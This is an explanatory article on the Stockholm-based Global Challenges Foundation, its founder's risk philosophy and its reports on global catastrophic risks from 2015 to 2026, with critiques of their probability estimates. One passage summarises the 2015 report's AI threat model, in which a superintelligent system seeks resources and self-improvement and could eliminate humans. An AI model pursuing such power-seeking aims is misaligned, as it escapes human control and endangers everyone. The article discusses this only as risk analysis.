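# The Global Challenges Foundation and Its Philanthropy on Global Catastrophic Risks

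## The founder, his money and the foundation he set up

The Global Challenges Foundation is a private non-profit foundation in Stockholm that tries to reduce global catastrophic risks by improving how countries make decisions together. László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian refugee who became one of Sweden's most successful private investors, set it up in 2012 with SEK 500 million of his own money. The foundation gives grants and runs its own projects, including a series of risk reports and the New Shape Prize, a competition for new models of global governance.

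A global catastrophic risk is a possible event or process that would seriously harm humanity across much of the world, such as a nuclear war or a very severe pandemic. Definitions differ on how large the harm must be. *América Latina y los riesgos catastróficos globales*, a study by the research organisation ORCG of how Latin American countries manage risk, sets no minimum and uses the term for anything that could gravely damage human well-being on a global scale. Existential risks are the narrower class that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

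Global governance means the treaties, organisations, rules and informal arrangements through which states and others handle shared problems without a world government. Effective altruism is a movement, strongest in Britain and the United States, that tries to find where money and work do the most good and direct them there. Donors who choose causes this way, above all Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), began funding work on catastrophic risks around the same time as Szombatfalvy.

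### From Budapest to the Stockholm stock market

Szombatfalvy was born in Budapest in 1927. After the Second World War he began a law degree but soon switched to art, which was then the least politically sensitive subject, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He became a professional illusionist. In 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule, he fled to Sweden. He arrived with nothing and took whatever work he could find, including magic shows in the refugee camps.

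The founder went to business school and then worked in the finance department of Shell's Swedish arm. In the mid-1960s he started buying shares with SEK 6,000. He left Shell in 1971 to trade full time, and stopped actively managing his shares when he turned sixty in 1987, with a fortune of about SEK 250 million. By 2013 he reportedly had SEK 1 billion, most of it in Castellum, a listed property company.

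His reputation rests on a reported return of 30 percent a year for 46 years. The arithmetic is correct, since 6,000 kronor compounding at that rate would grow to about SEK 1.05 billion. But the fortune grew much faster in the first two decades than it did later. After 1987 it only quadrupled in 26 years, which is about 5.5 percent a year, not counting money he spent or gave away.

Szombatfalvy invested without a formula. He studied a company, its industry and its managers, talked to people in the market, and made an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast of how fast the dividend could grow. He focused most on what the company earned on its own capital, because that determines how much it can pay out and still expand. He looked for cheap, low-risk shares and kept them for a long time.

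Szombatfalvy was interested in world politics before he retired. Anders Wijkman, a former member of the European Parliament who wrote the foreword to Szombatfalvy's first book, recalls a phone call from the early 1980s, when Wijkman headed the Red Cross in Sweden. Szombatfalvy wanted to fund a feature film, whatever it cost, that would turn world opinion against nuclear weapons and promote a new world order. He hoped for a director like Ingmar Bergman, but Wijkman tried and failed to find one.

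### The argument of *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time*

*The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* came out in Swedish in November 2009, and Robert Skole's English translation (Szombatfalvy, 2010) followed a year later. The book is short and reads like the work of a company analyst who has turned to studying the planet. Szombatfalvy (2009) tells readers that he is not a scientist and that he is applying a way of thinking about risk to facts that others have gathered.

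He begins with four "mega-problems": climate change, other environmental damage, organised political violence and poverty. Each makes the others worse. Drought deepens poverty, for instance, and poverty feeds conflict over water and land. No country can solve any of them alone. He treats poverty somewhat differently, as the problem that already causes the most suffering but is least able to threaten humanity as a whole.

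Then he asks how big the risks are, and complains that hardly anyone in politics has tried to find out. A risk, in his account, has two components, the possible damage and the probability that it happens. For ordinary financial losses the two multiply:

risk = probability × damage

His example is a house fire. With simpler figures than his, a house that would cost US$500,000 to rebuild and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year carries a risk of US$500 a year. An insurer would charge that plus its own costs and profit.

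Szombatfalvy's central claim is that this equation fails when money cannot replace what is lost. He imagines parents in a fairly poor country whose small daughter has a disease that may kill her. A treatment abroad would cure her, and they borrow so much to pay for it that they will live far more poorly for five years. He thinks hardly any parents would have kept the money if the chance of death had been one-sixth as large, or one-thirtieth. As the possible damage grows towards infinity, the exact probability stops mattering, unless it is so small that people treat it as zero.

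The founder looks at what people already tolerate to draw a line between negligible and non-negligible probabilities. Commercial aviation had about one crash per million flights, and passengers boarded without worrying. He guesses that the public would not have tolerated a rate more than ten times higher. He holds that people need not worry about probabilities below the line, but that when a probability is above it and the loss would be huge and irreversible, any sacrifice smaller than the damage it averts is reasonable.

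If the damage is close to infinite, this rule justifies almost any sacrifice to prevent it, and it gives a government no way to decide which of two such dangers to tackle first. Szombatfalvy partly sees the difficulty. He warns that a large probability is still worse than a small one, and he says that reducing the odds is worth great sacrifice even where nobody can remove the danger. He thus takes probability into account without specifying how much weight it should carry.

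Szombatfalvy covers climate change most fully. He converts the bar charts in a survey of 43 climate experts, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, into percentage probabilities for five irreversible events before 2200. The 15 experts who felt qualified to judge Greenland gave, on average, a 20 percent chance that nearly all its ice would melt if warming stayed below 2.7°C, and a 67 percent chance if it passed 4.7°C. For the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest, the figures were 17 and 45 percent. His averages count every expert who expected no such event, or no dangerous result from it, as a zero.

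He also sets out how far temperatures might eventually rise at different concentrations of greenhouse gases. At 450 parts per million, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN's climate science panel) gave a range of 1.4 to 3.1°C in 2007, while a synthesis of eleven studies gave 0.8 to 6.4°C. Szombatfalvy points out that even these ranges leave out the extremes at both ends. Like the pessimistic dividend forecast, a climate risk assessment has to allow for the worst outcomes, so it has to include the extremes.

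He compares such figures with the risks of flying and driving and finds them far higher. The comparison is loose, because a crash rate applies to one flight and the survey covers nearly two centuries. But even a traveller who took ten flights a year until 2200 would run a total risk of about 0.2 percent, a hundredth of the experts' figure for Greenland in the mildest case. His estimate for runaway warming, in which thawing permafrost releases enough gas to drive further warming by itself, has much weaker support. He starts from one Russian researcher's remark in a newspaper interview and assumes a bell-shaped curve for the temperature at which the process would begin.

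He offers no such numbers for war, and sees little sense in putting a probability on a third world war. Instead, he relies on close calls. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a computer warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and did not pass it on. He was right, but the outcome had depended on one man's judgement.

Szombatfalvy names three underlying reasons why humanity has let such risks build up: population growth, states that are "far too sovereign", and poor understanding among politicians and the public. The passage on population has aged worst. He writes that no woman has a human right to more than two children, although he recommends milder measures: education, health care, family planning and jobs for women.

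His argument rests mainly on national sovereignty. Countries now deal with shared dangers through voluntary agreements, in which he finds three faults: talks drag on while the problem grows, national interests weaken the result, and nobody can punish a government that breaks its commitments. Each state may also treat its forests, emissions and birth rate as internal affairs. Nuclear disarmament fails for a related reason. In a world without nuclear weapons, the United States would be far stronger than any other country because of its conventional forces, so any nuclear power that distrusts it will keep its own weapons. Only a system that settles disputes peacefully and disarms every country could change that.

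He compresses the case into a chain of four statements:

1. Only global action can solve global problems.
2. Global action requires global decisions.
3. Only a supranational body, one with authority above that of states, can take global decisions.
4. No effective body of that kind exists.

Szombatfalvy concludes that the gravest risks persist because the world has no institution able to manage them. His argument depends most on the third statement, but one of his own examples fits it poorly. Most countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a supranational body forcing them to, because the danger was near and the remedy fairly cheap.

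He wants to replace the present system with a "global legal order". He rules out a United States of the World because countries differ too much in language, culture and politics. States would survive, but an assembly would make binding decisions on global questions, international courts would settle conflicts between countries, and a neutral enforcement body would replace all national armed forces. He would not require members to be democracies, because that condition would end negotiations with China and others before they began.

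The obvious danger is that someone could take control of such a powerful body. Szombatfalvy's answer is partly to demand rules for membership and voting so "watertight" that no state or group could turn the assembly to its own ends. If nobody can design such rules, he proposes estimating the risks of the best system available, comparing them with the risks of leaving states fully sovereign, and choosing the smaller. This is a sensible test, but he never carries it out. He calls the disadvantages of a global legal order almost non-existent in theory, and writes more about the complaint of bureaucracy than about tyranny. The foundation's first risk report gave this danger more weight, listing "future bad global governance" among its twelve risks.

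He expected the new order to take many years and wanted ordinary negotiations to continue in the meantime. For climate policy, he suggested that political leaders ask scientists to report on the worst possible damages and their probabilities, and that the public discuss how much sacrifice was rational and how countries should share it. He also admitted that his case had a large gap. Nobody seemed to have produced a detailed proposal for a safe supranational system, and he thought this was the hardest real obstacle. The book closes with a rule from his old profession, that one should never stake more than one can afford to lose.

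### The gift and the organisation

In 2012 Szombatfalvy donated the SEK 500 million, about half his fortune and worth roughly US$74 million at that year's average exchange rate. The gift became public in March 2013. The foundation's stated purpose was to spread knowledge of the most pressing global risks and to stimulate discussion of better and fairer ways to manage them. These aims are close to the two gaps he had identified in the book. *12 Risks with infinite impact* (2015), the foundation's first risk report, by Armstrong and Pamlin, names his work in the book as its basis.

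In its early years the foundation also repeated his conclusion almost unchanged. Its *12 Risks with infinite impact Executive Summary* describes climate change, other environmental damage and political violence as problems that "appear insurmountable without an international body with decision-making mandate". The foundation has since softened its wording, and its *About* page describes a mission to "facilitate the changes needed in global governance" through reform processes, networks and partnerships. Those changes could include a supranational authority or much smaller reforms to the United Nations. The foundation supports only activities with no political or religious affiliation.

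Bowlsby and Patterson (2019), in *Global Challenges Foundation*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Participedia, report that most of the foundation's money came from Szombatfalvy and that it paid for both the foundation's own projects and grants to other groups. The foundation's web pages on its history, aims and organisation include no accounts, so they don't show its current assets, its annual spending, or whether it relies on investment returns or is using up its capital.

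In the Stockholm School of Economics' *Private wealth, public good*, the philanthropy researcher Stefan Einarsson counts about 17,000 public-benefit foundations in Sweden with roughly SEK 418 billion between them, an average of about SEK 25 million each. Szombatfalvy's gift of SEK 500 million was twenty times that average. But the sector as a whole paid out close to SEK 10 billion in 2024, only about 2.4 percent of its assets. At that rate, an endowment of SEK 500 million would pay out about SEK 12 million a year, or a little over US$1 million. That would fund a small staff and a few grants, which is very little compared with the size of the problem he set the foundation.

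Szombatfalvy chaired the board until his death in August 2022. Five of the seven members listed on the Global Challenges Foundation's *Organisation* page still come from his own world of Swedish finance and the business press. Four of them, including the chairman, Jan Andersson, have worked for the same business magazine, *Affärsvärlden*. The fifth, the hedge fund manager Magnus Angenfelt, wrote the book that ranked Szombatfalvy as Sweden's best investor and the third best in the world. The other two members are a labour lawyer and Anna Lindstedt, a diplomat who was Sweden's chief climate negotiator during work on the Paris Agreement.

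Expertise on the risks themselves comes mainly from the staff and six advisers. Johan Rockström directs the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, and the coral reef ecologist David Obura chairs the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. Richard Gowan follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, and Joshua Lincoln is a former UN official. Natalie Samarasinghe, who has worked on UN strategy and advocacy, won a New Shape Prize before becoming an adviser. Jens Orback is a former Swedish minister for democracy. None of the six has a background mainly in artificial intelligence, biological weapons or nuclear arms.

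The secretariat has shrunk from the 15 employees that Bowlsby and Patterson counted in 2019, when Fredrik Karlsson was executive director. The current staff list has seven people, one of them on parental leave, with separate heads for climate and for "common security", the foundation's term for its work on peace and systemic risk. Anja Olin-Pape became executive director on 1 July 2026 after six years at the foundation, where she had led its work on UN reform.

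The Global Challenges Foundation's *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026) presents her appointment as continuity with the founder, but the risks it lists differ somewhat from his. In 2019 the foundation's list was still close to the one in the book: climate change, other environmental damage, political violence, extreme poverty and population growth. The 2026 announcement gives climate change, biodiversity collapse, nuclear weapons and AI as examples.

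## The first two risk reports, made with Oxford researchers

Szombatfalvy had complained that hardly anyone in politics tried to measure the gravest risks. The foundation's first large project was an attempt to measure them, with help from the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom started the collaboration. He directed the university's Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre on threats to humanity's long-term survival. The resulting report, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, came out in February 2015. The foundation lists it as *12 Risks with infinite impact*.

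Dennis Pamlin managed the project for the foundation and wrote most of the report. Stuart Armstrong, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, wrote the chapter on the risks themselves. Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, led the literature review and helped work out how to choose the risks. Pamlin and Armstrong thank Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers who were early figures in effective altruism.

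### How the authors chose the risks

The report defines an "infinite impact" as an outcome in which civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers, or in which all human life ends. It also defines a lower "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to set off a chain of events that could end in an infinite impact. Experts consulted for the report suggested two billion deaths within a fairly short time as a working figure for this threshold.

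Armstrong and Pamlin write that none of their twelve risks is likely to cause an infinite impact directly, and that some physically cannot. They mostly study disasters on the scale of two billion deaths, and whether humanity would recover from them. But they don't use that threshold consistently. For ecological catastrophe they look for a collapse that would leave two billion people "suffering", and in explaining what they left out they speak of two billion "negatively affected". They mention elsewhere that about two billion people already live in poverty, so the looser wording sets a far lower threshold.

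Baum's review began with 178 books and reports. From the wider literature he picked out 40 publications that surveyed at least three global dangers. The team obtained 22 of them and added ten annual risk reports from the World Economic Forum, which it counted as one source. Climate change came up in 21 of these sources, nuclear war in 18, pandemics in 17 and AI in 11. The coders counted generously, treating a general discussion of nuclear weapons as a mention of nuclear war. They then checked the list against the websites of 19 organisations that worked on several dangers at once. This method measures how much attention a danger gets from people who write about such dangers, which is only a weak guide to its seriousness.

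Armstrong and Pamlin excluded a danger if its effects were too limited (tsunamis, genocides), if nobody could do anything about it (a nearby gamma-ray burst), or if another item already covered it. They excluded population growth for the last reason. Szombatfalvy had named it as one of three underlying causes of the world's risks, but Armstrong and Pamlin treated it as a trend that worsens other dangers and expected no direct harm from any plausible population size.

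Two workshops in January 2014 reviewed the list, one with risk researchers in Oxford and one with people from finance at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. They removed nothing and added global system collapse, a breakdown of the world's economic and political systems, although little research could confirm how bad it would be. That addition is hard to reconcile with the authors' description of the list as risks for which peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of an infinite impact. They found no such estimate for three of the twelve risks.

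### Why an infinite loss breaks the calculation

The report starts from the same formula as Szombatfalvy's book, probability times damage. If the damage really is infinite, the product is infinite for any probability above zero, so a one-in-ten danger comes out as bad as a one-in-a-billion danger. The formula also can't measure an improvement. If a government cuts a danger from 10 percent to 1 percent, the risk is infinite before and after, and the reduction, infinity minus infinity, is undefined.

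Armstrong and Pamlin say they don't mean the word literally. They chose it to mark a class of losses for which the usual tools of economics don't work. Cost-benefit analysis commonly discounts the future, which makes a loss a hundred years away look small. That can be reasonable when later generations will be richer and can repair the damage, but it makes no sense if there are no later generations. Governments also can't learn by trial and error from a disaster that nobody survives.

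For readers who need a finite number, they work one out:

- Humanity lasts another 50 million years, and a life lasts 100 years, which gives 500,000 generations.
- With six billion people in each generation, three quadrillion people have yet to live.
- At US$28 million per life, a figure from the American judge Richard Posner, the loss comes to US$84 sextillion, or 84 followed by 21 zeros. (The authors print 86.)

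A finite figure does make it possible to compare dangers again. But even the smallest probability in the report, 0.00003 percent for a supervolcano, gives an expected loss of about US$25 quadrillion when multiplied by US$84 sextillion. That is more than 300 times what the world produced in a year at the time, so comparing costs with expected losses would justify every conceivable safety measure. Since the loss is the same whichever danger causes it, the useful question is which measure reduces the probability most for the money, and the report never quite addresses that.

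Armstrong and Pamlin also borrow a method from industrial safety. Engineers plot how often accidents at a plant would kill at least a given number of people. Regulators then divide the chart into risks they won't tolerate, risks the operator must reduce as far as is reasonably practicable, and risks small enough to ignore. A few local projects add a ceiling, a death toll that no design may make possible, however unlikely. Armstrong and Pamlin propose exploring a worldwide ceiling at the infinite threshold. This could work for things that people choose to build, such as an engineered virus, but not for asteroids and volcanoes. They concede that humanity cannot yet eliminate some of these risks and has to decide what probability it will accept. Like Szombatfalvy, they don't say what that probability should be.

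### The twelve estimates

The authors gave each risk two probabilities where they could find any, one for crossing the threshold and one for an infinite impact. The probabilities covered the next 100 years, except those for climate change, which covered 200 because of the long delay between emissions and effects. The authors called the numbers placeholders and hoped that others would improve them.

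Several of the numbers are based on one source, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). In this informal survey, people at an Oxford conference in July 2008 gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100.

| Risk | Crossing the threshold | Infinite impact | What the numbers rest on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme climate change (200 years) | 5% | 0.01% | Studies of emissions and of how strongly the climate responds; few give probabilities |
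| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% | Analyses of how deterrence could fail, models of nuclear winter, an expert survey |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% | Actuaries' models, expert judgements on influenza, deaths in 1918–20 |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | None given | Papers on ecosystem collapse, conversations with Johan Rockström |
| Global system collapse | None given | None given | No estimate found |
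| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% | Craters, fossils and the tracking of objects near Earth |
| Supervolcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% | How often such eruptions happened in the past |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% | Papers on biological weapons and terrorism, the 2008 survey |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% | Military and risk studies, the 2008 survey |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% | The 2008 survey, a blog post and its comments |
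| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% | The 2008 survey |
| Future bad global governance | None given | None given | No estimate found |

The asteroid figure has the firmest basis. A chance of 0.00013 percent per century means one such impact roughly every 77 million years, and researchers can check that rate against the geological record. The supervolcano figure also comes from past eruptions, but they are so rare that the uncertainty is large, and the endnote meant to list the figure's sources is blank.

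The other estimates are much less reliable because they depend on human behaviour. For nuclear war, Armstrong and Pamlin point out that the targets are secret, that nobody has seen a nuclear explosion in a modern city, and that much depends on how a few people act under stress. For pandemics, they found many estimates for milder outbreaks but very few for one that would kill two billion people. The ecological figure draws partly on discussions with Rockström, who then sat on the foundation's board. Armstrong and Pamlin describe their report as based on peer-reviewed evidence, which overstates the support for a good part of this table.

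Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that a disaster, once it has crossed the threshold, becomes permanent. The authors mention this chance only in passing. It is 1 in 500 for climate change, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 50,000 for a natural pandemic. The authors say the figure for pandemics is low because a disease kills people but leaves buildings, machines and farmland intact, so the survivors have more to rebuild with. An engineered pathogen would also leave the buildings standing, but its implied chance is 1 in 100, and the authors don't explain why this is 500 times higher than for a natural pandemic.

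If the risks were independent, and half the climate figure applied to this century, the threshold estimates excluding AI would imply about an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster on that scale within 100 years. The infinite-impact figures are much smaller. For the seven named risks other than AI that have such a figure, they add up to about 0.035 percent. The figure for unknown consequences is 0.1 percent, nearly three times that total. The AI estimate ranges from zero to 10 percent, and its upper end is almost 300 times the total for the seven risks.

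The overall estimate of an infinite impact depends almost entirely on AI, which the authors call the risk "where least is known". They reason that an extremely intelligent system would be hard to control and would probably try to gain resources and increase its own abilities, whatever goal its makers had given it. Unless that goal included human survival, it could create a world without humans. The two AI figures are the same because a system able to kill billions could probably kill everyone. The authors add that a safe system of that power could help humanity against most of the other risks. They also warn that the available estimates come from a small group, many of them with "a passion for AI".

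That warning applies to the whole 2008 survey. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are likely to be more worried about it than most. Their median guess for human extinction by 2100 was 19 percent, almost twice the total of the report's figures, even using its highest estimate for AI. Armstrong and Pamlin must have set the answers aside or scaled them down in places, but they don't show their calculations.

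Bad governance is on the list because governments might fail to solve problems they could solve, such as extreme poverty, or might build something actively harmful, such as a worldwide totalitarian state. The authors found no way to estimate the probability of either, or to judge whether lasting oppression would be worse than billions of deaths. They connect bad governance to all the other risks, because better institutions would make every risk easier to manage and worse ones would aggravate them all.

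Pamlin and Armstrong's report complicates the case that Szombatfalvy, the foundation's founder, makes in his preface, where he regrets that the world has no body able to make global decisions. They agree that the risks call for new forms of cooperation, but write that this is "not a question of establishing a 'world government'". According to their list, a powerful global authority could itself become one of the twelve catastrophes.

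Their proposals are accordingly modest. They include networks of leaders, early warning systems, better risk assessments that cover unlikely extremes, and an indicator of global risks and opportunities. The boldest is to explore setting up a Global Risk Organisation. The foundation paid for some follow-up. Baum lists grants of US$55,000 from the foundation in 2015 for an initial assessment of the probability and effects of nuclear war and for a quarterly report on global risks and opportunities.

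### The 2016 report

The foundation worked with Oxford researchers again on its next report, the first in a series. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) set out the main dangers, how likely they were, how they affected one another and who ought to act on them. Four of the five authors worked at the Global Priorities Project, which the Future of Humanity Institute describes as a joint project with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the effective altruism movement's central organisations. The fifth, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, came from the institute. This collaboration was the closest the foundation came to the movement before it later moved away.

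The new report used a lower and clearer threshold than infinite impact. In the definition ScienceAlert quotes, a global catastrophe is an event that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or do comparable harm. In 2016 a tenth was about 740 million people, little more than a third of the 2015 threshold.

The report separated dangers that could strike at any time from those that were unlikely then but might grow. According to Gizmodo Australia, it ranked nuclear war and pandemics, both natural and engineered, as the likeliest, followed by severe climate change, climate engineering that goes wrong, and AI. Asteroids and supervolcanoes were improbable but would be very damaging. Sebastian Farquhar, who directed the Global Priorities Project, told the Press Association, in remarks that IFLScience carried, that these were things that "probably won't happen in any one year", though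 history showed many of them to be likelier than people assume. Some coverage was less careful and made the report sound like a forecast of disaster within five years.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that the risks remain and may be growing, and they address their recommendations to the international community. They want governments and health agencies to plan for much worse pandemics, nuclear states to keep reducing their arsenals, and countries to cut emissions. They mainly ask for more research on newer technologies, whose dangers are still hard to judge. Existing governments and institutions could do all of this without the supranational authority that Szombatfalvy thought essential.

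### Where the 9.5 percent came from

Few people remember the report for its recommendations. Its best-known claim was that human extinction is over five times likelier than a car crash to kill an ordinary person. The claim rests on a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. The chance of getting through one such year is 0.999, so the chance of extinction at some point in a century is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5 percent

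The arithmetic is right. The 0.1 percent comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which used the figure for a different purpose.

When economists compare a cost today with a benefit in a hundred years, they usually give the benefit less weight. One reason is that people in the future will probably be richer. Another is a pure preference for the present, which discounts people's welfare merely because they live later. Nicholas Stern and his team thought this preference was unfair to future people. The only reason they accepted for this kind of discounting was that future people might never exist, and they chose a rate of 0.1 percent a year to represent that possibility. At that rate, a benefit a century away keeps about 90.5 percent of its weight (0.999^100).

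Nobody had measured that rate. The Stern Review remarked that an extinction risk of almost 10 percent a century seemed high. The rate can't have held for most of the past, because at 0.1 percent a year, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 1 in 10^87. It could be true today only if modern technology had made the world far more dangerous, and Stern's team did not try to show how much more.

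The car-crash figure also needs some reconstruction. Robinson Meyer, who reported the claim in *The Atlantic* (*Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, 2016), used American figures that put the chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime, which fits a life of about 78 years. The assumed extinction risk over the same 78 years is 7.5 percent, nine times as high. Worldwide figures come closer to the report's "five times". About 1.25 million people a year were dying on the roads in a population of 7.3 billion, or 1.7 percent over a century, and the assumed extinction risk for a century, 9.5 percent, is between five and six times that.

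*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016), an essay by a specialist in risk communication, traces how the claim became stronger as it was repeated. In the body of the report, the authors wrote that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance, which was loosely true. They then put the car comparison on its own full page with the words "if this estimate is correct", which turned an assumption into an estimate. Meyer wrote that the foundation "estimates" a 9.5 percent chance of human extinction within a hundred years. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a summary by HughPickens.com on the technology site Slashdot, went further and gave 0.1 percent as the foundation's own figure for extinction through climate change or accidental nuclear war, although Stern's number had never been tied to any particular cause.

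A critic on Tumblr soon pointed out the mistake. According to Sandman, the Global Priorities Project accepted the criticism in an errata note that linked to it, and asked *The Atlantic* to correct its article. The magazine changed the text and added a note explaining that it had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". The magazine's note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" a year, which is ten times too high.

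Opinions differed on how much harm this had done. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, a commentary on the bioethics site BioEdge, wrote that the episode "doesn't inspire a lot of confidence in the ethics of existential risk". Sandman was more forgiving and thought the authors had corrected the error about as well as anyone could expect, and that their main argument didn't depend on it. People wear seat belts even though any one journey is very unlikely to kill them, so a low probability is no reason to ignore a much larger danger.

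That defence is sound as far as it goes, but the comparison was meant to show that the danger is large, and it doesn't show that without the 0.1 percent figure. In the foundation's own earlier report, from 2015, the chances of an infinite impact from everything except AI add up to about 0.14 percent over a century, roughly a seventieth of 9.5 percent. On those figures, an American would be about eight times as likely to die in a car crash as in an extinction event. An AI risk of around 1 percent would make the two about equally likely, and one of 10 percent would make extinction far more likely, so the result depends on the AI estimate, the least certain number in the table.

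A weaker version of the claim doesn't depend on Stern. Sandman counts two events in history that killed at least a tenth of humanity, both pandemics. Two in about two thousand years is again 0.1 percent a year, though for a much smaller disaster. Anyone alive during such an event would have at least a one-in-ten chance of dying in it, so the yearly risk to each person is about 0.01 percent, close to an American's risk of dying in a car crash. The estimate is crude, since people in those centuries had neither modern medicine nor nuclear weapons, but it is based on actual events and supports treating a catastrophe of that size as an ordinary risk worth insuring against.

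Sandman also doubted that a better statistic would have changed much. He argues that people tend to treat a danger that seems extremely unlikely as impossible, and that many who do take it seriously feel unable to do anything about it or don't see it as their responsibility. Telling them again how serious it is may only push them further into denial. This is a problem for the foundation, which was founded partly to spread knowledge of the risks.

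## The later reports and opinion surveys, 2017 to 2026

The foundation turned the 2016 report into a series titled *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with further editions for 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The editions have been biennial since 2022, although the foundation still called the 2024 one its "annual review" in a press release, *Anticipating 2024*. The early editions tried to cover every major danger, while the later ones collect essays on a few dangers and on how governments could manage them together.

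| Edition | Main risks covered | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, climate engineering, AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes | One report by five researchers |
| 2017 | Weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, AI | Expert chapters and three research articles |
| 2018 | Weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, solar geoengineering, AI, unknown risks | A chapter on each danger and another on its governance |
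| 2020 | Weapons of mass destruction, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, AI | Much as in 2018 |
| 2021 | As in 2020, with added pieces on black holes, nanotechnology and quantum computing | Much as in 2018 |
| 2022 | As in 2020, with added chapters on population size and climate tipping points | Much as in 2018 |
| 2024 | Climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction | Twelve signed essays |
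| 2026 | Climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, asteroids | Short overviews, each with a signed article |

### From estimates to essays

The 2017 edition added descriptions of the official bodies and rules for managing the risks, according to PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017), a summary on a UN disaster website. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, covered the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, according to her research centre in Vienna, the VCDNP (2017). The report ended with three research articles on nuclear war, AI and climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and often permanently.

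The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2018* gives each of ten risks two chapters, one on the danger and one on who governs it. The report still includes the founder's formula, written as "probability x impact", but has no table of probabilities like the one in the 2015 report. Instead, the chapters explain how much researchers know about each risk and what raises or lowers it.

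The nuclear chapter in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* is typical. Russia and the United States each had about 6,500 warheads. A powerful modern weapon would kill 80 to 95 percent of people within one to four kilometres. In one model, a war with 4,000 explosions would cool the planet by 8 degrees for four to five years, and most survivors would starve. The chapter contains no estimate of how likely such a war is.

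The 2018 edition also argues briefly for treating extinction as a special case. It compares three outcomes: everyone lives, 99 percent of people die, or everyone dies. Though most readers would expect the biggest difference to be between the first and second outcomes, it holds that the difference between the second and third is far bigger, because extinction also removes every later generation.

The argument is sound if one accepts that future lives count, but the numbers behind it are careless. The writers expect at least 2,000 billion more lives if the population stays at 7.5 billion for another 10,000 years. That assumes an average lifespan of 38 years. With a lifespan of 75 years, the total would be 1,000 billion. They also expect "hundreds of millions of generations" in a few hundred million years, or about one generation every year. At 25 years per generation, there would be about ten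 million.

This way of thinking came from the research community that had helped with the first two reports. The 2018 contributors included five people from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on dangers from powerful technologies, two from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of a similar centre in Cambridge. Of those eight, only Ariel Conn was still contributing in 2020, by then as a consultant. Nobody from the three organisations contributed to the 2024 edition.

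Covid-19 was a vivid example of what the foundation had warned about. In his foreword to the 2020 edition, Jens Orback, then executive director, called the pandemic the best possible argument for closer global cooperation. The longest chapter in the foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022), at eleven pages, was on pandemics, and Orback warned there that Covid-19 would not be the last.

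Other passages hardly changed from one edition to the next. From 2018 to 2022, the introduction to nuclear war kept the statement that such a war "might be closer today than it was a decade ago". By 2022 Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Orback wrote in the foreword that the use of nuclear weapons was more likely than at any time since the nuclear age began. The 2020 and 2021 editions also promised ten key risks but had main chapters on only eight, counting nuclear weapons separately from biological and chemical ones. Because these editions gave no probabilities and reused passages, a reader comparing them would have struggled to tell which dangers had grown.

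The Global Challenges Foundation cut its list of risks to three in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024). Three of the report's twelve essays describe these risks, and the other nine propose changes to global governance. Orback calls the risks "three of the most prominent", and the introduction describes them as among the most significant today. Neither explains why the foundation dropped pandemics. AI has no chapter either, though the introduction makes a general remark that the effects of new technologies depend on who controls them.

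The foundation's reports became less informative when it stopped publishing estimates. The numbers from 2015 were poor, but readers could see that AI dominated the total and could dispute the figure. Readers can't tell from the three opening essays of 2024 whether nuclear war or ecological collapse is more likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

But the later editions are much better on institutions. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021), Kennette Benedict of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* explains who enforces the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and how arsenals fell from 68,000 warheads in the late 1980s to about 14,000. She also reports that 54 countries had ratified a treaty banning the weapons by June 2021, and that none of the nine nuclear states had joined the negotiations. A diplomat can use these facts more easily than a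 guessed percentage, and they are harder to misquote than the 9.5 percent chance of extinction from 2016.

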